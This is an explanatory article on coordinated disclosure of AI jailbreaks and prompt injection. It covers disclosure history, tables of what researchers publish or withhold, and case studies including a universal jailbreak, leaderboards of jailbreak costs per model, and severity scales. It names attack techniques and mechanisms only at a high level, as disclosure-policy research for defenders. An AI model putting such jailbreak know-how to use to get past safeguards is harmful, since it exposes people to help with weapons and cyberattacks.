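# What AI security researchers publish about an attack, and what they hold back

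## What is coordinated disclosure, and how does it apply to attacks on AI systems?

In coordinated disclosure, an outsider who finds a security flaw in a company's product tells the company first, and the public learns the details only after the company has fixed the flaw or an agreed time has passed. Software security researchers arrived at this practice after years of argument. People who test AI models by attacking them have since adopted it, though it suits AI less well than software.

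A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as helping someone build a weapon. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, and sometimes on several companies' models.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The danger depends on what the model can access. An attacker can do far more harm through an assistant connected to a person's email and calendar than through a chatbot with no such access.

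*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. AI companies hire outside experts to do it, and independent researchers also do it on their own initiative.

### From finding to publishing

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), a manual from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into steps. First, a researcher finds a flaw, describes it in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and reports it to the vendor, the company that makes or runs the affected product. The vendor's analysts confirm that the flaw is real and rank it against their other reports. The vendor then develops a fix, in software usually a patch, and the researcher may check that it works. Finally, the vendor, the researcher or both publish a description of the flaw and its remedy, so that everyone who runs the product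 knows to install the patch.

The embargo is the period between report and publication, normally with a deadline, when only those who can fix the flaw know its details. If the flaw affects many vendors, or a vendor does not answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator, who finds the right contacts, passes on the report and tries to keep everyone to the same timetable. CERT/CC has done this work since 1988.

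### Between secrecy and full disclosure

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw quietly told the vendor and hoped for a repair, according to the security expert Bruce Schneier (2001) in *Full Disclosure*. In November 1988, the Morris worm, a self-spreading program by a Cornell graduate student, crippled much of the network that preceded today's internet. Less than two weeks later, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) was formed at Carnegie Mellon. DARPA (1988), the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the team and announced it as, among other things, a focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities. William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists who had led the response to the worm, told *Communications of the ACM* that CERT was meant to be a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want made public.

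CERT became a clearinghouse that verified the flaws researchers sent in, alerted the vendors, and published the details once a fix was available. Schneier saw that this gave vendors little reason to hurry, because CERT would not publish a flaw until it was fixed. Many flaws stayed open for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish.

Full disclosure, which means publishing everything at once whether or not a fix exists, grew out of that frustration. One of its main venues was Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that maintained the list, defended full disclosure in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, arguing that the honest person who reports a flaw is often not the first to find it, so secrecy can leave the owners of vulnerable machines unaware of flaws that attackers already know about. Opponents replied that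 published attack code helps attackers who could not have written it themselves. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called the practice "information anarchy" and pointed to Code Red, Nimda and other malicious programs that had followed researchers' demonstrations.

By then a compromise was taking shape. Bugtraq encouraged its contributors to warn the vendor before posting. Schneier, who defended full disclosure, wanted researchers to give the vendor a few weeks' notice and then publish as promised. In a 2007 essay, he explained that notice works because the threat of publication moves a vendor to act almost as well as publication does, provided that researchers are prepared to publish. CERT/CC, which started from the side of secrecy, also reached a middle position, citing research in which neither total secrecy nor immediate full publication served society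 best.

Schneier's 2007 essay also says that, for a time, researchers announced that particular flaws existed but withheld the details. Vendors called the flaws "theoretical" and didn't fix them until somebody built a working attack. Schneier was arguing a case and gave no figures, so it is hard to know how common this was. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* still lists limited disclosure as an option, in which the researcher withholds the attack code and other technical details but tells users enough to protect themselves. The aim is to slow attackers down until a fix is in place.

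### Where an AI model differs from ordinary software

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) made an early case that the software disclosure process needs substantial changes before it can handle AI. Much of their argument concerns problems other than attacks, such as biased models and error-prone spam filters, but two of their points apply directly to jailbreaks: AI models are hard to repair, and people disagree about what is wrong with them.

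A programmer who finds a missing check in a piece of code can add it, but a model has no such line to correct. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its architecture and redefining its purpose as possible remedies. A vendor can also add a second model as a filter. With a hate speech detector, for example, the system can block hate speech that the language model still produces. An attack may still get through if it takes a form that the filter does not recognize.

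It is also not always clear whether a fix has worked. Models behave probabilistically, so an attack that succeeded eight times in ten before a fix might succeed once in ten after it. This is one reason Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want reports to state how often the bad output appears. Cattell and colleagues also warn that a problem solved in one version of a model may recur in the next, and propose that vendors keep old reports and test new versions against them. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install a patch. But outsiders often cannot tell which version they are using, and after the change they can no longer reproduce the original problem. The rule "publish after the fix" is clear when a patch has a release date, but when a model has become somewhat harder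 to attack, someone has to decide what counts as fixed.

Software products can share a bug because they share a component, and the component's maintainer can then repair it. But the same jailbreak can work on models that different companies trained separately. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one jailbreak that affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and another that affected seven. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own but thought that their reach raised the risk. It notified the first vendors on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published on April 25, which gave the first vendors 50 days' notice and X 17.

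More recipients also mean more chances of a leak, a risk CERT/CC's guide describes for embargoes in general. A researcher who publishes as soon as the quickest vendor has finished its fix leaves the slower vendors exposed. In the extreme case, there is no obvious vendor to tell. CERT/CC once issued a notice about a weakness in all classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, a common training method. The inventors of the method do not run the affected products, and outsiders often cannot tell which products use it.

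Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, so that anyone can download and run it. This raises a different difficulty, because the company can release a safer version later but cannot recall the copies people already have. Old software has a milder form of this problem, since many owners never install patches, and CERT/CC's guide describes connected devices that a vendor may be able to fix only by replacing the hardware. But the owner of a vulnerable device is the likely victim of an attack and so has a reason to patch it, while a person who wants a model's help in making a weapon has a reason to keep the old version. An embargo that lasted until every copy of such a model was safe would never end. Schneier supported full disclosure but thought it wrong to publish flaws in critical systems when a fix is difficult and the harm would be serious. Whether that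 exception covers a downloadable model depends on how much harm the model can help someone do.

It can be unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw. The CVE program, which assigns standard identifiers to publicly known software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A chatbot that answers a question it should have refused may not meet this definition, since it may have leaked no private data and is still running. Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed the broader word "flaw", for unexpected behavior outside the model's declared purpose and limits. But the vendor writes that declaration, and vendors differ in how much they declare. Meta documented its Llama 2 model at length, while Mistral wrote very little about its base model, which it meant for others to build on. A vendor can also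 state that prompt injection is out of scope. To address this, Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to hear appeals when a vendor rejects a report, and a clause that brings common uses of a model into scope even if the vendor never listed them.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that depends less on what the vendor has put in writing. It defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviors that allows a breach of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is close to CERT/CC's definition of a software vulnerability, with safety added to security, and it easily covers jailbreaks.

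Vendors still differ on which attacks they treat as vulnerabilities. Google's program for AI vulnerabilities accepts three of the four categories of prompt attack that Google defines, and sends reports about forbidden content elsewhere. DeepSeek, the only company whose statement appears in CERT/CC's notice of April 2025, replied that the report described a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The notice lists DeepSeek among the affected services but records its status for that jailbreak as "not affected". *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that 36% of the vendors had no disclosure channel.

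### Reporting since 2024, and the choice that remains

Cattell's framework was mostly untested when it appeared, as its lead author acknowledged in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*. Parts of it were tested at Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. The plan was for participants to file reports against a model's published documentation, for vendors to respond, and for independent experts to settle disputes.

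In a March 2025 paper that Longpre and Appel summarize, 34 authors proposed a standard report form and a safe harbor, meaning a vendor's promise not to punish or sue researchers who act in good faith. They also wanted a central body that would pass each report to every company it concerns, and to the public after a delay.

In 2026, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues presented FLARE-AI, an open-source form that implements part of that plan. It produces one standard report and can send it to several recipients. Before building it, they surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organizations, but only three accepted anonymous reports. They also found that many AI researchers did not know which channels existed, and they link this to the number of jailbreaks that people simply post on social media. According to Carnegie Mellon University's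 *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI reports can now go straight to CERT/CC, whose staff can alert the affected vendors and issue CVE identifiers.

These projects mostly concern how a report reaches the people who can act on it. That need is real. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the few channels AI companies offer for reporting jailbreaks can come with a non-disclosure agreement and no guarantee of action. The projects leave open how much of an attack a researcher should show to everyone else, and when. One answer is to divide the write-up. The researcher publishes the general part at once: that the flaw exists, what kind it is, which models it affects and roughly why. The operational detail, meaning what someone would need to run the attack, goes only to the companies that could fix the flaw.

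Suppose a small team finds a universal jailbreak. Its public post states that the attack worked on most of 200 harmful test requests, that it affects models from three companies, and that all three have had the details since May 4. The post also explains in one sentence that the attack works because the filter that screens a request and the model that answers it can interpret the same text differently. The private report contains the exact prompts, the template behind them, the code and the settings. The team had difficulty deciding only whether to publish the sentence about the cause. It helps other companies look for the same flaw, but a few more words about which texts the filter and the model interpret differently would show an attacker what to type.

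## Which parts of a write-up are published, and which are held?

Several layers of information lie between the bare claim that a flaw exists and the text of a working attack. An explanation of the flaw's cause falls between these extremes, so it is hard to classify as something to publish or hold back. The table lists the layers from least to most usable.

| Layer | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
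|---|---|---|
| The claim that a flaw exists | A reason to test their own systems and ask for details | A sign that a search is worth the effort |
| Affected models and success rates | Vendors learn that they have a problem, and customers can compare products | A choice of target |
| Attack category | An idea of which tests to run first | A direction in which to search |
| Broad mechanism | A chance to repair the cause instead of blocking one prompt | An idea that they must still turn into working text |
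| List of components | Combinations to test, where earlier tests may have covered each technique alone | A short selection from the many public techniques, without the arrangement |
| Template | The means to reproduce the attack on any request and to recognize its variants | A reusable attack that needs only a new request |
| Exact prompts, code and settings | Proof of the finding, training examples and a way to check a fix | An attack that takes no skill to run and works at volume |
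| Harmful outputs | Evidence from which a specialist can judge the danger | The harmful information itself |

The order is approximate. Harmful outputs come last because someone who has a model's answer no longer needs the jailbreak, but a vague or mistaken answer may do less damage than a good template. Success rates are more dangerous to publish when the researcher breaks them down in more detail. An average over eight models is of little use to an attacker, but a table of rates by model and kind of weapon shows which model to try first for each kind.

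Few defenders need the details in the lower rows. A vendor needs the template or the prompts to reproduce an attack and check that a fix works, but a regulator or a hospital choosing a chatbot can act on the top few rows. This makes splitting a write-up attractive, since the public loses little when the lower rows go only to vendors.

Some researchers publish the material in the lower rows anyway. JailbreakBench, a public test suite for attacks and defenses, has a repository where anyone can load the prompts of published attacks, the models' responses and the attack settings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the field has hesitated to release such material, but defends the release by arguing that developers can train models on the prompts to make them more resistant.

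Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) object in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that a developer can raise a model's score by training it on public test prompts, without making it any safer against other attacks. Both points can be true, since a prompt is not much use as a test once a model has been trained on it. Open release is also easier to justify for attacks that are already in the literature, as JailbreakBench's first entries were, than for a new one that still works on current models.

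### Why "mechanism" falls on both sides of the line

A researcher can describe how an attack works at almost any level of detail. *Should We Publish AI Attacks We Discover?*, from Failure-First, a project that studies how AI systems fail, gives an example of a publishable statement: "format-lock attacks exploit the tension between instruction-following and safety training". A defender can learn from this that a conflict between two training goals needs attention, but an attacker would still have to find a format that works, phrase the request and try it on a model. Adding the format would save the attacker much of that work without changing the explanation, and adding the wording as well would turn the explanation into a template.

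Maple and colleagues suggest deciding by whether a piece of information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone would need to exploit it. By this test, the same kind of explanation can be safe to publish for one attack and unsafe for another. If an attack depends on months of careful tuning, a researcher can explain its cause quite fully. But some jailbreaks are little more than an idea that anyone can type in once they have heard it, so even a one-sentence explanation of them should be held back with the operational detail.

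MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, keeps its taxonomy of jailbreaks in a public repository. The taxonomy classifies jailbreaks by how they get past a model's safeguards, in four families, eight categories and 17 specific mechanisms. But Maple and colleagues do not disclose which attacks they ran under each heading. Developers can therefore check whether their own tests cover all 17 mechanisms without attackers learning which version of each one MLCommons thought worth using.

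0DIN, a program that Mozilla founded in 2024 to pay researchers for reporting flaws in AI models, is less consistent about how much it publishes. Each entry in its *Public Disclosures* has an abstract of a sentence or two. One abstract names two broad techniques, authority impersonation and task reframing, and gives no further detail. Another specifies the format in which the attacker requests the answer and mentions character replacements without listing them, which leaves a reader less to work out. 0DIN grades both flaws "Low" in severity, so the extra detail does not reflect a difference in danger, at least by its own grading.

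### Where researchers make the cut

The MLCommons benchmark has unusually explicit release rules. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight downloadable models, first unaltered and then altered with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They published an overall grade for each model, the gap between its safety rates with and without the jailbreaks, and results for each type of harm and category of attack, averaged across the models. They withheld the altered prompts, the reusable templates, the procedures for transforming a request, the code and the detailed settings, and reserved the evidence for authorized reviewers.

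They applied the same thinking to the automated judge that decides whether a response is unsafe. They published its scoring rules and measured error rates but withheld its prompts and decision thresholds, because a developer who had them could tune a model to score well with that judge. Unlike researchers reporting a single flaw, those who publish a benchmark have to protect the test as well as the public, so some of what they hold back would be of little use to an attacker.

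Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged the material by the worst harm it could realistically cause, not the harm they thought typical. For indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical and biological ones, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models. They applied the same scrutiny to child sexual exploitation, the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. But child-safety experts advised them that figures for each model would help organizations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons now plans to publish them once it can attach margins of error.

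The same condition is why the current release has no figures by model and type of harm for any category. The judge's error rate is still above target, and each type of harm has only 24 original requests. So a gap in a published table may mean that the researchers did not trust the number, and outsiders could be wrong to read it as a sign of danger.

FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave leads, publishes what MLCommons withholds. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four commercial models by how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $24 for Grok 4.5 if the attacker wanted help only with cyberattacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable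 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds a taxonomy of the building blocks FAR.AI used to assemble its attacks and excerpts from actual jailbreaks, though FAR.AI held some attacks back. FAR.AI argues for naming models because an attacker refused by one model will try others, so the weakest model sets the level of safety for everyone, and public comparison puts pressure on its vendor. An attacker would also use the ranking to find the weakest model. By publishing it, FAR.AI is betting that the vendor will respond to the pressure before many people act on the prices.

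In *ADVERSA*, a much smaller study, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran 15 conversations in which one model tried to persuade three commercial models to carry out harmful tasks, and four attempts succeeded. Owiredu-Ashley names the framings that worked (academic, simulated and operational contexts) but leaves out the exact wording, arguing that a precise template could help attackers "without commensurate research benefit". The paper also leaves out the descriptions of two of the five tasks. Other researchers can ask the author for the missing material.

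Owiredu-Ashley notified no vendor because the framings were widely known and the study had identified no new technical vulnerability. This reasoning is only partly convincing. If an old framing works on a new model, a defense has failed, and the vendor could use the exact conversation to find out why. However, the study had only one conversation for each pairing of task and model, which left little to investigate.

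The harder decision in *ADVERSA* was to release the attacking model, which Owiredu-Ashley had trained specifically not to refuse requests to write attacks. GPT-4 had refused about 85% of such requests in preliminary tests, so the release removes a real obstacle. Anyone with the model can generate new prompts of the kind the paper withholds. Owiredu-Ashley accepts that both attackers and defenders could use the framework, but expects people to use it mainly for defense.

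Failure-First faced almost the same question and decided the other way. Its program, which mutates prompts, tests the results on models and keeps the most effective, produced 39 attacks over four generations. Failure-First published what it learned, including that the program could not discover attacks that required an understanding of meaning. The project withheld the code, starting prompts and scoring functions because they would make it easier for anyone to produce attacks at scale. The table above has no row for this kind of tool, but it belongs near the bottom because one copy can yield any number of prompts. Failure-First calls its decision a judgment call on which reasonable people disagree.

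Failure-First's general policy is to publish only patterns. It says its public findings describe "what fails and why, not how to make it fail". The project has cataloged 82 jailbreak techniques and collected 132,416 test results on 190 models. It publishes the classifications, statistics and analysis of causes, but keeps the prompts in a private repository. Before publishing a finding, the project scores it on how new and specific it is, how easily someone could automate it, whether its value to defenders is in proportion to the risk, and whether defenders can act on it. The lead researcher must also work out the least disclosure that would still serve the defensive purpose. The policy describes the project's datasets and tools as open source, but this evidently cannot include the private prompts or the attack generator.

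Under its terms, the 0DIN program recommends that researchers first submit only a high-level abstract and a list of affected models, holding back the full details of the attack. Within three business days, the staff tell the researcher whether the flaw is in scope and what it might earn, and the researcher then decides whether to send the rest. The information in the top rows of the table is enough for both sides to agree on a price range.

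0DIN's public entry *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Interactive Lab Worksheet" Tactic* lists 21 affected models from eight companies, names the attack category ("deceptive formatting"), and describes the broad mechanism in one sentence. 0DIN rated the flaw "Low" for severity and, on a separate scale, Level 3 ("Significant Risk") for social impact. The entry is dated December 18, 2025, and became public on July 20, 2026. Even after publication, the full prompts and their variants were available only to paying customers. The public index showed 92 entries and counted another 767 as hidden.

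Software researchers who withhold an exploit usually mean to release it later. *P2Patch* (2026), a project on automatically repairing software flaws, withheld working exploits for flaws that were not confirmed fixed. Each exploit will become public once the affected project ships a fix or its maintainers agree that release poses no risk. Maple and colleagues, Owiredu-Ashley and Failure-First give no such timeline for releasing their prompts. One likely reason is that a jailbreak, unlike a patched bug, can work again on the next model.

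### A universal jailbreak, layer by layer

Rich Barton-Cooper, who wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* with Gleave, had to decide whether to publish or hold nearly every layer in the table. In August 2025 Barton-Cooper was at MATS, a research training program in AI safety, working on monitors that detect covert misbehavior by AI agents. The monitors need examples to learn from, so Barton-Cooper built a tool that generated fictional records of agents misbehaving, and planned to release the code.

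On September 9, Barton-Cooper began to wonder whether someone could misuse the tool's main prompt. Two or three hours of changes turned it into a jailbreak that worked reliably on one model, and about three days of testing showed that it worked on three of the four leading models of the time. If the data-generation tool had been released as planned, it would have made something very close to the jailbreak public without anyone having decided to publish an attack. Barton-Cooper now advises researchers who build tools that elicit bad behavior to ask, before release, how many changes would turn the tool into a working jailbreak.

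The public write-up came out in 2026, after Barton-Cooper reported the jailbreak to the vendors that could be reached. The results are disclosed more fully than any other part. Barton-Cooper tested 23 models from seven companies on 179 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and counted an attempt as successful only if an automated judge gave the answer the highest possible score. The jailbreak succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on the nine most vulnerable models. It never succeeded on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

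The write-up also breaks the figures down by type of harm and by whether the model reasoned before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, complied with 26 of the 29 cyber requests when its reasoning was set to the minimum. MLCommons withholds results at this level of detail. Barton-Cooper used a larger set of requests than MLCommons's 24 per category, but the set was unevenly divided, and the main comparison comes from a single run. Under MLCommons's standard of accuracy, some of these figures could not have been published yet.

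The write-up explains that the attack is a reusable template into which any request fits, and that it combines four known techniques, with references to earlier research on each. It omits how Barton-Cooper used or combined them, but marks where the author removed such passages so that readers can see what kind of information is missing.

The most unusual part is the ablations, which remove one component at a time and measure how much worse the whole performs without it. Barton-Cooper published the success rates for each model but labeled the components only by number, with a short key that appears only in the private version. Readers can see that some parts of the prompt matter more than others, but not which techniques they are. Barton-Cooper concedes that the redacted version conveys limited information, and a developer who has only the public chart can do almost nothing with it. With the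 labels restored, a developer could tell which component to detect first, and an attacker could tell which ones to keep.

Barton-Cooper treated the models' harmful answers similarly. The write-up gives section headings and word counts for a few of them, but omits quantities, procedures and technical parameters. An expert biologist at SecureBio, which works on biological risks, reviewed some of the biological answers from Gemini and Grok models. The biologist found the technical instructions sometimes incomplete or scientifically flawed, but judged that the models had provided extensive, actionable detail on high-risk topics. This assessment gives the public a reason to take the finding seriously without seeing the answers.

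The full prompt stays private. Barton-Cooper has shared it with affected labs and written a private report that labs and government AI safety institutes can request. Applicants must give their name, organization and intended use.

Barton-Cooper defends the published part on two main grounds, that every component technique was already in the literature and that the results are useful to developers and the public. The first ground is weaker than it looks because, by Barton-Cooper's own account, the main finding is that leading models remain vulnerable to a combination of techniques even though their defenses may cover each one separately. An attacker therefore needs to know which of the many public techniques to combine, and the write-up gives that selection. Owiredu-Ashley's argument that the framings are familiar has a similar gap, because even if a framing is old, the knowledge that it still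 works on a particular model can be new.

FAR.AI's results suggest that the selection of components may not help an attacker much. Its automated search found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 by recombining simple building blocks, without Barton-Cooper's list. Another jailbreaker independently came up with a prompt that had similar features. The list therefore probably saves an attacker a little time and money on poorly defended models, and it describes nothing that works on the models that resisted the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper withheld the arrangement of the components, which could still matter a great deal.

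Barton-Cooper admits to "significant uncertainties" about how much detail is safe to publish on universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's leaderboard offered some precedent for the level of detail Barton-Cooper chose. But any public detail could help an attacker, and even the results table could steer attackers toward the easiest models. Barton-Cooper thinks the reporting system has a gap, because an independent researcher had to decide this alone. Failure-First makes the same complaint and calls for a shared framework for the whole field.

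Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose that the non-disclosure agreements researchers sign when they join a vendor's red-teaming program should cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work "at a high level" once the vendor has fixed the flaw or an agreed period has passed. This would settle the last two rows of the table, but a researcher could still consider a list of components high-level when the vendor considers it operational.

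## How does a researcher judge whether a finding is dangerous enough to hold?

Researchers can judge a finding using a written policy or a severity score. Some organizations have policies that sort flaws by type and by what keeping them secret would achieve. Others score a jailbreak by assigning points for different aspects of its danger and converting the total into a grade.

### Transluce's two categories

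The nonprofit Transluce evaluates AI systems and publishes what it finds. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (version 1.0, August 2026), it normally tells the vendor about a security vulnerability before it tells the public. It treats most other problems as behavioral flaws and decides case by case whether to warn the vendor first.

To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

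- The flaw is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and would gain meaningful help from it.
- A specific technical fix exists, and the vendor could feasibly make it.

Conventional security holes, such as those that expose private data or take a service offline, are generally dangerous enough to hold, but most weaknesses in a model's safeguards are not. Transluce makes an exception for the few weaknesses it considers most severe and least disputed, either because they concern a subject such as offensive hacking or biology, or because, like universal jailbreaks, they are broad enough to be used for such purposes.

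The behavioral category includes some very serious problems. Transluce's examples include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, hate speech, extremism and the sexual grooming of minors. To decide whether to tell the vendor about such a flaw first, Transluce asks whether the flaw has a feasible fix or is an unsolved scientific problem, and whether the vendor is likely to fix it within a reasonable notice period. It also asks whether keeping the flaw private for that long would help or harm the public.

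Transluce's categories depend less on how bad a flaw is than on who would use the information. That probably explains why grooming is in the same category as sycophancy. Parents who learn that a chatbot is unsafe for children can choose another one, and the news does little to help a malicious person.

Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak would probably count as a security vulnerability. Almost everyone agrees that a model should refuse the requests it got answered, and the biologist's review suggests that some of the answers could have helped an attacker. It is harder to say whether a fix exists. A vendor can train a filter to catch one reported template, but it cannot stop every jailbreak. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS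 for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article on severity scoring. Transluce presumably means a fix for the particular attack, since it names universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability.

The definition of a security vulnerability requires a fix, so a dangerous jailbreak for a model that anyone can download may not qualify, because the company cannot fix copies already downloaded. Transluce would then have less reason to warn the company early, because the company could do little with the time. But Transluce would have more reason to keep the details from the public, perhaps permanently, which one of the policy's exceptions allows.

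### When Transluce departs from its own rules

Transluce makes an exception for information hazards, meaning information that would foreseeably do more harm than good if disclosed. Its examples are child sexual abuse material and specific details that would help someone produce dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. It is especially concerned about flaws that nobody can feasibly patch, including those in downloadable models. It may also give the vendor more specific information than it gives the public.

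Researchers also withhold details for reasons that have little to do with danger. Transluce tries to supply reproducible examples of each flaw, but, like MLCommons, it may withhold some attack prompts so that vendors cannot tune their models to the test. It may also redact sensitive personal information found during an evaluation.

A vendor can lose advance notice of a flaw if it has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives vendors a reason to treat researchers decently, but the flaw could then become public before anyone has started to fix it, and the vendor's users would bear some of the risk.

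The exception for binding agreements could matter most, because Transluce may be least free to publish flaws in the systems it can examine most closely. When it gets privileged access to evaluate a system, it may sign an NDA in return that prevents it from following its own policy. In that case, it promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the contract allows.

Transluce generally publishes even a security vulnerability within 60 days of notifying the vendor if the system is publicly available, unless the two agree on a longer period and the vendor is making a good-faith effort to fix it.

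Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under requirement 5.4, as Transluce describes it, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover in independent evaluations. Outsiders can then compare an evaluator's conduct with its stated rules, but the judgments made in applying those rules are harder to check. Two careful people could disagree about whether a jailbreak gives attackers "meaningful" help, and Transluce's policy has no scale for comparing their answers.

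### Two scales for cyber jailbreaks

Software security has had such a scale for nearly two decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10, so vendors, security teams and regulators can discuss it in the same terms. In July 2026, after a jailbreak report led to the temporary suspension of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It hoped to give AI companies and governments a consistent way to discuss the risk from a particular jailbreak.

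In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on it in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

Both scales cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and both use almost the same four measures. The Forum scores each measure from 0 to 3. Anthropic scores capability gain from 0 to 4, and its scores for the other three measures also start at 0.

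| Measure | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: what the attacker could not do before | 0 if existing tools do as much; 4 if the output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | 0 if existing models or tools do as much; 3 if the model is about as capable as one with no safeguards |
| Breadth, or scope: how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability; more for each wider range of targets and tasks | 0 if it works for one action or target; 3 if it works in at least two unrelated categories of attack |
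| Ease of weaponization, or deployment: how much work remains once the attacker knows the technique | More points as the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill | 0 if a highly skilled person must steer the model; 3 if a novice can run an automated attack |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get the technique | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential; the maximum if it is public or as good as public | 0 if finding it takes heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure; 3 if anyone can look it up |

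Anthropic uses "capability gain" when considering skill at hacking and "ease of weaponization" when considering skill at prompting language models. A jailbreak that only an experienced prompter can operate might still show expert hackers something new, in which case it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. The attacker gains less if most of the model's answers are useless and an expert has to pick out the good ones, because the model was supposed to replace that expert.

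On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest grade, CJS-0 ("informational"), whatever its other qualities. Without this rule, a harmless trick could earn points for being well known and easy to use. For any other jailbreak, the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a grade from CJS-0 to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each grade to be several times as serious as the one below it.

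An assessor who thinks the points understate the danger can raise the grade that comes from the total, but nobody can lower it. Anthropic suggests raising the grade if the jailbreak has produced something that needs a response on its own, such as a critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The assessor might also raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other unresolved findings.

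Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4, the top of its scale, to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, is rated CJS-0, the bottom of the scale, because it comes from common tutorials.

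The Forum rates a jailbreak's severity by capability gain and scope, and its likelihood by ease of deployment and discovery. It adds the two scores to get a final rating between low and critical. Capability gain matters most and can keep the final rating high or low. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps someone flood a website with traffic. Attackers can already buy that service, so the capability gain is 0 unless the model does it better than the sellers. The Forum stresses that a vendor should still deal with a jailbreak that scores 0, using its usual policies and the standard ratings for software flaws.

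A jailbreak's grade can fall without any change to the model, because capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The capability gain would have been large if a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, but it would be zero today because every scanner detects it. A researcher who holds details because the model is unusually capable should therefore repeat the assessment as other tools catch up.

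### How publication changes the grade

Both scales include how easily an attacker can obtain a technique, so the researcher's own decision to publish affects the score. Suppose a team has used an expensive automated search to find a jailbreak that helps with several unrelated kinds of cyberattack. On the Forum's scale, the team scores the gain in attackers' capability at 2, because it is substantial but not complete, and the scope at 3. It scores ease of deployment at 1, because a user needs some skill to adapt the jailbreak to each request. The table gives the total score for each of four possible write-ups.

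| What the team publishes | Capability gain | Scope | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| The general part, including a list of components | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| The general part and the template | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Everything, including code that adapts the template automatically | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 |

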